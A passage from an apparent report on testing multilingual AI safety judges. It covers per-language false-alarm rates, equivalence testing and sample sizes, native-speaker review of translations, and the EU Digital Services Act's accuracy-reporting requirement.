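| English | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
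| Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% |

The average false-alarm rate of 23.9% hides much higher rates in Hindi and Thai, where the classifier flagged about two thirds of the harmless prompts. Astroware labels the rows for these languages "Indic" and "Southeast Asian", but the table's averages are correct if it covers only the 17 languages in PolyGuard's test, where Hindi is the only Indic language and Thai the only Southeast Asian one. In that case, the two matching scores of 86.1 that Astroware presents as independent evidence probably come from the same test.

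The choice of English baseline also affects the comparison. Astroware compares the other languages with an English false-alarm rate of 4.3%, measured on different benchmarks, and concludes that Arabic is about five times worse. On the same test, English and Arabic have nearly equal false-alarm rates.

Reporting both error rates also helps show why a classifier performs worse in one language. In signal detection terms, the classifier's bias (c) is about −1.0 in both English and Hindi, so its tendency to flag prompts is about the same in each. Its sensitivity (d′) falls from 3.5 in English to 1.1 in Hindi, so it is much worse at telling harmful Hindi prompts from harmless ones. Changing the threshold cannot bring both Hindi error rates down to English levels. Astroware reaches a similar conclusion and recommends adding more harmless Hindi training examples that resemble harmful ones.

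If 2% of prompts were harmful, then at these rates about 8% of the prompts flagged in English and 3% of those flagged in Hindi would be harmful. Live use would probably produce fewer false alarms, because safety tests tend to include harmless prompts that look dangerous.

### How often researchers check their judges

Researchers check multilingual judges, but often in the wrong languages. Of the 33 studies in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 23 compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check the judge directly.

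Some studies checked their judge only in English. One used a judge on dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese but compared it with human ratings only in English, where a labelled benchmark already existed. Three of the eight studies without a check judged text in languages with few digital resources, including Nepali and Yoruba. Three of the four studies on safety or toxicity made no direct check, which is worse than the average across the survey. This is a small sample, and the survey covers only one archive up to November 2025, but errors in safety research can be especially harmful.

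### A proposed standard

The following procedure is a proposal that combines the methods and evidence described so far, and is not an established standard.

The developer first writes down the policy, including which facts about the user's location matter and what the judge should do when those facts are unknown. The developer then chooses the main measure based on what the judge is used for. Before seeing any results, the developer also sets a minimum level for every language and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable gap from the reference language.

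The tolerance should reflect the consequences of errors. Each percentage point of false alarms affects 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless messages. A gap of 5 points may be acceptable for a filter that only sends messages to a second judge, but may be too large for one that blocks advice about a sick child. The tolerance for strictness should be set with similar care, because even a shift of 0.5 logits can add many false alarms. If merely rewording the English policy causes a gap larger than the tolerance, the judge isn't stable enough to pass in any language.

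### Testing for equivalence

An ordinary significance test can't show that a judge meets the tolerance. It assumes there is no difference between languages, and with few cases, it will usually fail to detect one. Fan and colleagues' comparison of English and German exam answers had this weakness. Treating "no significant difference" as a pass would give testers a reason to use fewer cases.

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. With a tolerance of 5 points, the tester starts by assuming that the gap is at least 5 points in either direction. They then run a one-sided test against each limit and accept the judge only if both tests reject that assumption. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and 5 points.

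| Violations in each language | Missed harm, English and Swahili | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significant difference? | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10% and 11% | −4.0 to 6.0 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | 10% and 11% | −1.3 to 3.3 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 10% and 12% | 1.0 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

These invented results assume that the cases in the two languages are unrelated. In the first row, an ordinary test finds no difference, but the true gap could still exceed the tolerance. In the last row, the judge misses more harm in Swahili, but the gap is small enough to accept.

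If the judge misses 10% of violations in both languages, the tester needs about 620 unrelated violations in each language to have an 80% chance of showing that the miss rates are within 5 percentage points of each other. If the tester uses translated pairs instead, and the judge's verdict differs between the two versions in 10% of them, about 340 pairs are enough. Tightening the tolerance to 3 points raises that to about 950 pairs.

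Testing many languages requires even more cases per language. If a judge performs equally in nine languages and has an 80% chance of passing the test in each, it would pass all nine only about 13% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Raising the chance of passing all nine to 80% takes about 610 pairs per language at the 5-point tolerance.

Equal error rates can hide verdicts that change in opposite directions. If the judge misses 5% of violations only in English and another 5% only in Swahili, the error rates are equal, but the verdicts differ on 10% of violations. The tester should therefore also limit how far the flip rate between languages can exceed the flip rate between reruns in the same language. Small samples make the flip rate uncertain. If 20 of 200 verdicts change, the flip rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 15%. If 100 of 1,000 change, the interval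 narrows to about 8 to 12%.

The minimum level needs its own test. If a judge may miss at most 10% of violations and actually misses 5%, the tester needs about 185 violations in each language to have an 80% chance of showing that the judge passes. For the most serious harms, the limit might be 5%. The tester can be 95% confident that a judge meets that limit if it catches all 59 violations in a sample of 59, but needs more cases if it misses even one.

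### Native review and retesting

Fluent speakers should check the translations, label the cases and write some original cases. In the joint exercise, the Malay translation of an English prompt about how to "forge" handwriting used *menyalin* ("copy"), which made the request sound more innocent. If a judge gave those two versions different verdicts, the difference wouldn't be the judge's mistake.

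Language models are poor substitutes for this review in the languages that need it most. When Astroware used a model to check Amharic translations of harmful prompts, the model rejected 29 of 30 that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched off this check for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba and relied on simpler filters, which can't tell whether a translation kept the original meaning. Hiring reviewers is expensive, but a developer that can't find a reviewer for a language has no good evidence that its judge works in that language.

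The results apply only to the versions of the model, policy and translations that the tester used, so changing any of them calls for another test in every language. Re-judging a small fixed set of cases is enough to reveal a large change, but showing that the judge still meets the tolerance requires the full equivalence test. The developer can publish the results on a Judge Card, with a row for each language giving the number of cases, both error rates and their confidence intervals.

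### What the law requires

Article 42 of the European Union's Digital Services Act already requires part of this. Very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated content moderation for each official language of the member states. The Act sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between languages, so a platform can comply while reporting that its moderation works much worse in Maltese than in English. The requirement also doesn't cover languages without official status in the EU, such as Swahili, or judges that developers use only to grade safety tests.
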